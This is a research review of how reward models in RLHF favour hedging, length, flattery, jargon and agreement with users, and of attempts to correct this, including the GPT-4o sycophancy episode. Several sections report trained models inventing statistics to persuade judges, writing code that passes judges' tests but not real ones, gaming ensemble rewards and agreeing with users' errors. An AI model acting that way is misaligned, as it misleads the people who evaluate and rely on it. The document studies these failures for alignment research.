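Before a reward model computes a score, it turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called activations. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to each bias. For hedging, they averaged the activations of many hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scaled the result to length 1:

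$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}} \rVert}$$

The two groups contain the same questions and answers, so the difference should mostly reflect the hedge. The researchers then subtracted the part of each new answer's activations $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

This step requires no retraining of the reward model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of the activations along $p$. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, $w \cdot h$, so the step changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Here $p \cdot h$ measures how strongly the hedge is represented in the activations, and $w \cdot p$ measures how much each unit of it changes the score.

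If a reward model adds 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1.5 for hedging, a hedged correct answer scores half a point below a confident wrong one. Removing the hedging direction eliminates the penalty, so the hedged correct answer scores 1 point above the wrong one.

The real models behaved similarly. After the hedging correction, hedging changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points. Removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long solutions from 56% to 76% and left its accuracy on short ones almost unchanged. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% after the length correction.

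After the correction, a reward model still usually scored the direct right answer above the hedged version when it had ranked the question correctly, but it favoured the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations when it had ranked the question wrongly. The activations apparently contained some information about how reliable the ranking was, which the penalty for hedging had hidden.

#### Why agreement is harder to remove

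Suppose agreeing with the user adds 2 points to a reply's score. When the man says that twelve tablets are fine, the reward model favours the correction by 1 point on the facts alone, but the bonus makes the agreeing reply win by 1 point. Removing the agreement direction fixes this error. Now suppose another user correctly says that the limit for her tablets is six, but on the facts alone the reward model favours a reply that says eight by 1 point. The bonus makes the correct reply win, and removing the agreement direction makes the wrong reply win again.

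On BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions less often after the correction (16.0%, down from 36.5%). But right suggestions also helped it less often, leading it to the right answer on only 16.8% of the questions it had originally ranked wrongly, down from 57.0%. In mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures. It followed wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and benefited from right ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

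A second analysis supports this. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell hedged answers from direct ones using the model's activations. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.81 and 1.00, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 after they removed a single direction from the activations. They also tested whether a classifier could tell agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one. Its AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal, so unwarranted agreement had no clear direction to remove.

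The hedging analysis tests whether a hedge is present, while the agreement analysis tests whether agreement is justified. Hedging might appear just as hard to correct as agreement if the classifier had to separate justified hedges from needless ones. An experiment with confidence labels suggests this. When replies ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence, removing the associated directions at full strength raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. The same step cut Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because it also removed useful information.

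A bias that is large in specially written pairs can also have little effect on which response a reward model selects. Fein and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. The candidates may have differed too little in length for the bias to matter.

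### Flattery, jargon and vague replies

Those tests compare reward models with an answer key, whereas *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared them with people. It found that the reward models favored flattery no more than people did. GPT-4o rewrote replies to increase one feature, such as flattery, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choice became the standard. The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three large language models acting as judges.

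The reward models chose the flattering reply about as often as people did, roughly half the time, while the language models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human comparisons with a language model's judgments could therefore make flattery worse.

The reward models and the people preferred different replies in 40.6% of the flattery pairs, even though their averages were similar. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 50%.

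The result is compatible with the one on wrong suggestions because the two tests involve different kinds of replies. One flattery prompt asks whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. That question has no right answer, so a reply can compliment the user without saying anything false, whereas agreeing in the suggestion test always means endorsing an error.

The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness and jargon, choosing the vague or jargon-filled reply much more often. Together with the penalty for hedging, this could favour replies that sound sure but commit to little, such as telling someone who hasn't named his tablets that "Painkillers are generally safe when used as directed". These studies didn't vary vagueness and hedging together, so it is unknown whether the two effects add up.

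#### Counting wins exaggerates small biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Annotators chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other reply had none. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward margin of only 0.18. But a reward model that always added 0.18 points for jargon would favour it in every pair of otherwise equal replies, so a test that counts wins would show a 100% preference for jargon.

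The figures for agreement and hedging also count wins, so they don't measure how strongly a bias would push a policy. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$, a margin of 0.18 would move a policy that wrote each of two replies half the time to writing the favored one only 54% of the time. Under best-of-N, though, even a tiny constant advantage can decide between otherwise equal replies.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing reply had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell for vagueness and jargon but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models chose flattering replies slightly less often than people did, and retraining widened that gap.

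### When a reward model contradicts its own training data

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's scores with the choices it was trained on. The study used two OpenAssistant models, each with 435 million parameters. Both were trained on comparisons of summaries, web-based answers and replies to instructions, but only one was also trained on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The difference between them therefore indicates the effect of training on that dataset.

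GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held equal. Training on Anthropic's data broadly had the intended effect. A harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one without the data but 2.09 points higher with it, and the amount that eloquence added fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

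The trained model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs, a share Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". They also recorded how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator.

| Reward model's ranking | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the annotator with and without the data | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only with the data | 26% | 74% |
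| Matched only without the data | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of pairs, so the last column must cover only the others. On pairs where the reward model never matched the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model about two thirds of the time. Annotators may have made mistakes on these pairs, or the two models may share a misunderstanding of what is helpful or harmless. The study treats the annotator's choice as correct by definition, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

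Some resistance is also unavoidable because annotators disagree. If 74% of annotators would choose the better reply in every pair, and each pair records one annotator's choice, a perfect reward model would still contradict 26% of the recorded choices. Revel and colleagues found that many replies were hard to tell apart, and that reward models were more likely to misrank a pair when the rejected reply had good qualities or the chosen one had bad ones. Both findings suggest that noisy or ambiguous records account for part of the observed 26%.

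They then had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen reply became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong reply rose by 12% to 13%. A 20% chance of a switch, for example, would rise to about 22%. The effect is small, but it would favor a cheerful approval of twelve tablets over a sober correction.

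### What the benchmarks report

Benchmarks turn tests like these into scores that developers can compare. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct and incorrect replies in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake. When the wrong reply had the more elaborate style, the leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy, worse than guessing.

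RewardBench 2 gives a reward model one right reply and three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Its published results include three of the models Fein and colleagues tested.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 61.7 |
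| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 89.6 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 72.9 | 76.4 |
| Average of domains | – | 84.1 | 78.4 | 72.8 |

In 2026, Fein and colleagues reported higher totals of 89.4, 85.4 and 79.8 for the same models. The difference probably comes from how the dom ​scores were averaged. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts raises the totals to about 89, 84 and 79, because the difficult domains have fewer prompts.

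#### High scores on safety

Safety is one of the two best domains for all three models, which at face value counts against the idea that reward models do worst when the stakes are high. But the test covers a narrow kind of danger. Malik and colleagues describe each Safety item as one reply that declines a request and three that comply. On that description, a reward model that simply favoured refusals would get a perfect score. RM-Bench also includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and such a model would fail on those.

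Neither benchmark has a domain for medical advice or for users in crisis, where a reply can be harmless and still poor. Fein and colleagues' MMLU questions include medical subjects, but the results combine all 57 subjects. Fein and colleagues also mention mental health chatbots as a setting where biased rewards could be especially harmful, but they don't test replies to patients. These studies therefore don't show how well reward models score the conversations that worried the psychiatrists.

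A high safety score also does not rule out errors under social pressure. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 89.6 on Safety but still followed most wrong suggestions. The two tests measure different things, so a reward model can reliably recognise bomb-making instructions and still reward a user's mistaken sum.

#### Predicting how well the assistant will do

Malik and colleagues checked whether their benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 replies on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. In reinforcement learning, the score helped to identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good assistants. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they had started from a different language model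 than the assistant.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a worse problem with the older RewardBench, where higher scores among top models correlated with worse results after training. Neither finding directly concerns agreement or ambiguity, since a reward model can improve an assistant's mathematics while making it more willing to endorse false beliefs.

### Disputed cases rarely reach the test

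A benchmark can report accuracy only if the right reply to each prompt is known, so developers tend to remove prompts where it is unclear. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues kept a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. For Safety, they were deliberately cautious where users might disagree about what an assistant should do. Liu and colleagues started with 805 chat prompts and dropped 286 that didn't concern factual knowledge, then dropped more when annotators couldn't confirm the replies. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed pairs.

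These are sensible choices for testing whether a reward model can recognise an error. But suppose 30% of real comparisons are contested and a reward model ranks 90% of the rest correctly. With the contested pairs removed, its benchmark score is 90% whether it gives those pairs margins near zero or near 5. One version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scores 94.2 on RewardBench 2's Safety domain, although Zhang and colleagues found that a Skywork model of this size couldn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones by their margins.

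The Ties domain comes closest to filling the gap. One of its tasks is to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. This penalises strong preferences between equally good answers. But people don't object to "green" instead of "red", so the domain doesn't test disputes like the one about painkillers for a bad back.

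The Ties domain has only 102 prompts, and researchers who need a single best answer leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops it because it doesn't fit the paper's test format, and keeps the other 1,763 prompts. A benchmark for contested cases would have to keep every annotator's vote and check whether the reward model gives a 60/40 split a margin near 0.4.

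## What happens when an assistant is trained on a flawed or corrected reward

Researchers test how a reward model affects an assistant's behavior by training the same policy on different rewards and comparing the results, because a reward model's benchmark score doesn't show how the trained assistant will behave. If nothing else differs, a gap too large to be chance must come from the reward. Few experiments are that well controlled, so the comparison condition matters as much as the size of the result.

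### Wrong answers that judges accept more often

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on an imperfect reward makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks and had people judge the models' outputs from before and after this training.

In the first task, the policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and another with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), so hardly anyone could have read a whole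 passage in that time.

In the second task, the policy wrote programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This rule correlated with the judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts did with each other (0.63). Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

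| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

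With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6 points and judges' errors rose by 15.6. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the share of all answers that judges wrongly approved must have risen by about 11 points, and the share they wrongly rejected by about 5.

The researchers read the judges' comments to see what had fooled them. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy invented statistics and quotations, and the judge cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. In programming, one of the trained policy's programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made its mistake easy to find.

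Wen and colleagues also trained policies to maximize actual correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the earlier increase. On the reading task, though, the control rewarded only the chosen option and ignored the argument, so the policy got no reward for being persuasive.

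#### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the earlier paper's code and found that the reading task was nearly impossible during training. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

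The re-examination then repeated the general reward model's training with the full passages, a newer language model (Llama 3.1) and a justification before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. With the passages removed again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original pattern.

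According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author defended the missing passages by saying that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

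The re-examination repeated only one of the three settings and used no human judges. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively for its wrong answers, which is the effect Wen and colleagues measured. The original result therefore still shows what happens when a reward can't check the facts, the situation Lang and colleagues analysed in theory, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is in ordinary training. A reward model that scores a reply about painkillers also has no leaflet to check, but it may have learned the dose from its training text, so it falls somewhere between the two setups.

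*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that a model's approval ratings rose and its honesty fell after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's replies received an evaluator's top rating, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The experiment compares a model before and after training on one reward, so it can't show whether a better reward would have avoided this.

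### Rewards for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, changed the reward and measured how far a policy's stated confidence departed from its accuracy. They first added a line stating a confidence between 0 and 10 to replies from a benchmark. The reward models they tested consistently scored the same reply higher with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad.

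The paper then tests two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on pairs of replies that are identical except for their stated confidence. The model should score the confident version higher if annotators had preferred the reply, and the unconfident version higher if they had rejected it. This requires no new human judgements.

The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

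$$r_{\text{new}} = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $r$ is the score of the reply with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a reply that scores 2 receives a reward of 3 with full confidence and 1 with none. A reply that scores 0 receives −1 with full confidence and 1 with none. The policy therefore earns the most reward by stating high confidence only when the reply scores above the average.

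The table gives the calibration error for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) when it answered without showing its reasoning. Researchers compute this error by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

| Training | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
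|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 9.3% | 20.8% | 46.1% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary reward | 6.8% | 17.3% | 42.5% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary reward, with prompts asking for confidence | 9.6% | 22.2% | 54.8% | 89.5% |
| Retrained reward model, same prompts | 2.7% | 12.1% | 39.9% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted score | 3.2% | 4.6% | 34.9% | 80.3% |

In the paper's figures for Llama 3, ordinary training improved calibration in nine of twelve comparisons, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it worsens calibration. The improvement may have come from accuracy, which often rose too and closed part of the gap with confidence. The third and fourth rows are a cleaner test because those policies were trained on the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. The policy trained with the retrained reward model had a lower calibration error on all four sets of questions.

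Lowering confidence on every answer would also reduce the calibration error of a model that is usually overconfident, so a better test is whether the policy states higher confidence when it is right. On the science questions, the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, was 61% for the base policy. It fell to 50%, no better than guessing, after training on the ordinary reward with the confidence prompts, and returned to the base policy's 61% with the retrained reward model.

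Much of the overconfidence also remained. With the adjusted score, the model got about 10% of the mathematics questions right when it answered directly. If it was overconfident throughout, its calibration error implies that its stated confidence averaged about 91%.

Both corrections rely on the reward model or the annotators to rate good replies above bad ones. If a reward model scores "twelve is fine" above average, the correction for overconfidence rewards the policy for giving that reply with full confidence, which could make sycophantic replies more assertive.

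### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, corrected the reward for sycophancy directly. They trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output $S$ from the reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda S$$

They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much between replies as the original score did.

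For the test, a language model commented on 300 poems. The user said he really liked the poem in one version of each prompt, said he really disliked it in another, and gave no opinion in a third. The researchers measured how often the comments were more positive with each stated opinion than with none. They used the difference between these two rates to measure sycophancy, so an honest critic would score near zero.

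In best-of-N sampling with up to 32 replies, the difference grew with N when a public 13-billion-parameter reward model chose the reply, and shrank when the corrected reward chose it. The policy and prompts were the same, so the choice of reward caused the change. But the researchers only selected replies and didn't train a policy on the corrected reward. A policy trained on it might learn to get around the classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that such classifiers can be brittle. They left to future work how much the penalty harms other qualities of the replies.

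This success need not contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that unwarranted agreement had no clear direction to remove from a reward model's activations, because the poem test is easier. It only requires that praise not depend on the user's stated taste, whereas a reward model scoring a reply about painkillers also has to detect when the user is right.

A fall in sycophancy after a penalty also doesn't prove that the original reward caused any of it. Suppose a policy has learned from example answers to agree with the man about his twelve tablets 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing and correcting replies equally. Subtracting 1 point from every agreeing reply lowers the policy's rate of agreement to 14% with $\beta = 1$, even though the reward wasn't biased. To show that the reward contributed, a researcher must show that training on the uncorrected version makes the behaviour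 worse. Papadatos and Freedman show this for the poems. Leng and colleagues show it for training prompts that ask for confidence. With those prompts, the ordinary reward raised Llama 3's calibration error above the base policy's on five of six sets of directly answered questions.

#### Examples in which the user's opinion doesn't matter

Developers can also change the training data. Papadatos and Freedman describe an experiment in which Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google language model, on survey questions about language research. The user stated an opinion in each question, but the correct answer didn't depend on that opinion. The fine-tuning reduced sycophancy by 20% on average on questions of the same kind, but the reduction didn't carry over to questions about politics or philosophy.

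The models may have learned how to handle one kind of question rather than how to resist pressure in general. If so, a developer would need examples for every subject where users are likely to be mistaken, including medication. Some examples must also show users who are right. If the users are always wrong, a model can do well by always contradicting them, which would be as dangerous as giving in when someone correctly says that the limit is eight.

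This experiment changed the example answers rather than a reward model, so it shows that training data in general affects sycophancy. It does not measure how much of the sycophancy came from human comparisons.

### Ensembles and shared mistakes

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors will cancel out, which works when the errors are independent. Suppose a correction is truly 0.3 points better than an agreeing reply, but every reward model adds 0.5 points for agreement. Each model's estimate of the difference between the two replies also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

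| Reward models averaged | Chance that the correction scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 25 | 16% |

Averaging removes the random error and leaves the shared preference for agreement, so the larger ensemble picks the wrong reply more reliably.

A developer who uses several reward models can take the lowest score instead of the average, which penalises replies on which the models disagree. If four models add 1 point for agreeing with the user and a fifth adds none, the lowest score removes the bonus, while the average keeps 0.8 points of it. But if all five add the point, neither rule removes it. Reward models that predict a range of opinion have the same weakness.

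How the members differ therefore matters more than their number. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles whose members share a pretrained network with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. It concludes that ensembles mitigate reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answer) but don't eliminate it, and it analyses several real examples that they failed to prevent. Separate pretraining gives the members different ways of representing text, but it can't correct a preference for agreement that is already in the comparisons, because all the members learn from the same choices.

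Later reviews broadly agree. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) concludes from earlier experiments that ensembles help but aren't enough, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work that stresses diversity in the reward signals.

The problem also arises when language models judge the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve school mathematics problems from the verdicts of language models that had no answer key. With a single evaluator, accuracy improved at first and later collapsed. A panel of evaluators made the reward smoother, but after long training the policy had found tricks that worked on every evaluator, and the panel's reward was still rising while true accuracy fell.

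### Written rubrics and AI judges

Replacing human comparisons with written criteria should remove any preference for agreement that came from the annotators, but the criteria and the language model that applies them may introduce their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a language model's scores. They asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Several of the rubrics still rewarded sycophancy. The one for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

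For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one policy on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. Every policy started from the same model and was trained with the same method. The researchers then tested each policy on about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement, and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged.

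| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.9% |

All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. The average gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.9 after 1,000, so it was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

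This is unusually direct evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy, since the rubric was the only intended difference within each pair. But the effect is small, even though the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. For 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The policies trained on the opposite rubrics still agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time, so most of the behaviour in this experiment didn't depend on the choice of rubric. Longer training or a larger model might give different results.

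The training method may make small preferences matter more than they should. The policy writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two replies agree with the user and score 7.1, and two correct the user and score 7.0. The agreeing replies get a value of +1 and the corrections get −1, the same values they would get if the scores were 9 and 5. When agreement is the main difference between replies, a slight preference for it therefore pushes the policy toward agreement as strongly as a large preference would.

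#### A reward with visible weights

A developer can look for such a preference if the reward consists of separate criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the written constitution for Anthropic's Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 that varied in their experiments. A language model ranked candidate replies using the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum reproduced the rankings.

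The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, even though an AI judge guided by a constitution had replaced the annotators. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, the trained models became substantially less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training. The effect generalised better than in Wei and colleagues' experiment, though the two experiments used different models and tests.

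To score sycophancy, a grader compares the model's reply with new replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion. For the man with the tablets, it would check whether the answer changes when he doesn't say that twelve is fine. The grader doesn't need to know the right dose for this, whereas the minimal penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived applies only when the user is mistaken. The grader must separate opinions from relevant facts, such as the tablets' strength, because removing a relevant fact would change the question.

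Gaebler and colleagues also trained reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted criteria passed on much less of it. Fixed criteria limit what a reward can learn, but people still have to choose between goals and decide how much risk to accept. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful.

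The method selects the highest-scoring reply to each prompt and trains the model to imitate it. This applies less optimisation pressure than long reinforcement learning, and a policy under more pressure might learn to satisfy the grader in ways these experiments didn't reveal.

#### A reward without an answer key

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys whose correct answers are unknown. The rule rewards a respondent for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted, and for accurately predicting how common each answer will be. The paper used these scores, rather than human comparisons or a list of desired qualities, to train SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

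When training rewarded both parts of the score but not correctness, the sycophancy measure fell by 0.19 and accuracy when a user's statement was present rose by 0.13. Rewarding the prediction alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer, so the drop in sycophancy is weaker evidence for the new reward than it first appears. The paper's analysis can't explain this result, but the paper raises the possibility that the prompt, which describes the scoring rule, discourages agreement by itself.

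Rewarding only the surprisingly common answer, with the prompt that explains the rule, lowered measured sycophancy by 0.24 but also lowered accuracy by 0.25. The sycophancy score can mislead because a model that gives the same answer whether or not the user states a view counts as free of sycophancy, even when the answer is wrong.

### Sycophancy after rewards that a program can check

Rewards for results that a program can check don't directly favor agreement. Two of the three model families that Yang and colleagues studied were trained on such rewards after preference training. Their scores, where higher means more sycophantic, show how sycophancy changed with this later training.

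| Test | OLMo 3, before and after | Tülu 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Five of the six sycophancy scores rose after training on checkable results instead of preferences, although only OLMo 3's first two changed by more than 2 points. Its score on stated opinions rose by almost 12 points, more than preference training raised any score in the study. The study had no comparison model trained for the same time on another reward, so the cause could be the checkable reward, the prompts in that stage or something else in the procedure.

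Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each final model's activations, they found a direction that made the model more sycophantic when added and less sycophantic when subtracted. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets contained example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Preference data had a similar average score in two of the three families, but there was much less of it. The researchers caution that a high score only suggests that a dataset strengthened sycophancy. Proving it would require retraining the model without that dataset.

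## What deployed assistants show, and how far reward models explain it

Outsiders who test a released assistant can see its answers but not how a reward model scored them, because developers rarely publish their reward models. A sycophantic answer could come from a reward model's error, an earlier stage of training, or instructions added after training. In one well-documented case, the developer withdrew an update because it was sycophantic and named its reward signals as a likely cause.

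### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

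In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

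Changing the weights can reverse which reply scores higher overall, even if every signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction of the man with the twelve tablets 1 point above an agreeing reply, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 2 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction wins by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the agreeing reply wins by 0.2 points.

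OpenAI's explanation therefore concerns the mixture of rewards. OpenAI didn't say whether the primary signal was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the episode doesn't show that such a model was at fault. If the primary signal was such a model, it had been counteracting sycophancy.

OpenAI also called this an early assessment. The same update changed how the model used memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and added fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes a version trained with every change except the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect.

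#### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag it, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response.

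The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. Its measures included thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people used the product. If users rate agreement highly, training on thumbs ratings will make the model agree more, and the change will then look like an improvement in an A/B test.

High-stakes prompts didn't reveal the problem either. OpenAI's safety evaluations included questions about suicide and health, but the evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users, rather than harm to users with no bad intent, such as someone whose assistant encourages him to quit his job in a rage.

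OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned pre-release trials with volunteers and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A sycophancy test can show whether a new version is worse than the last one, but the developer still has to compare versions that differ in a single change to find out why.

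### Illogical medical requests

A user can also lead an assistant into error without wanting flattery. Someone who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Any answer that gives a reason is false, because the two are the same drug.

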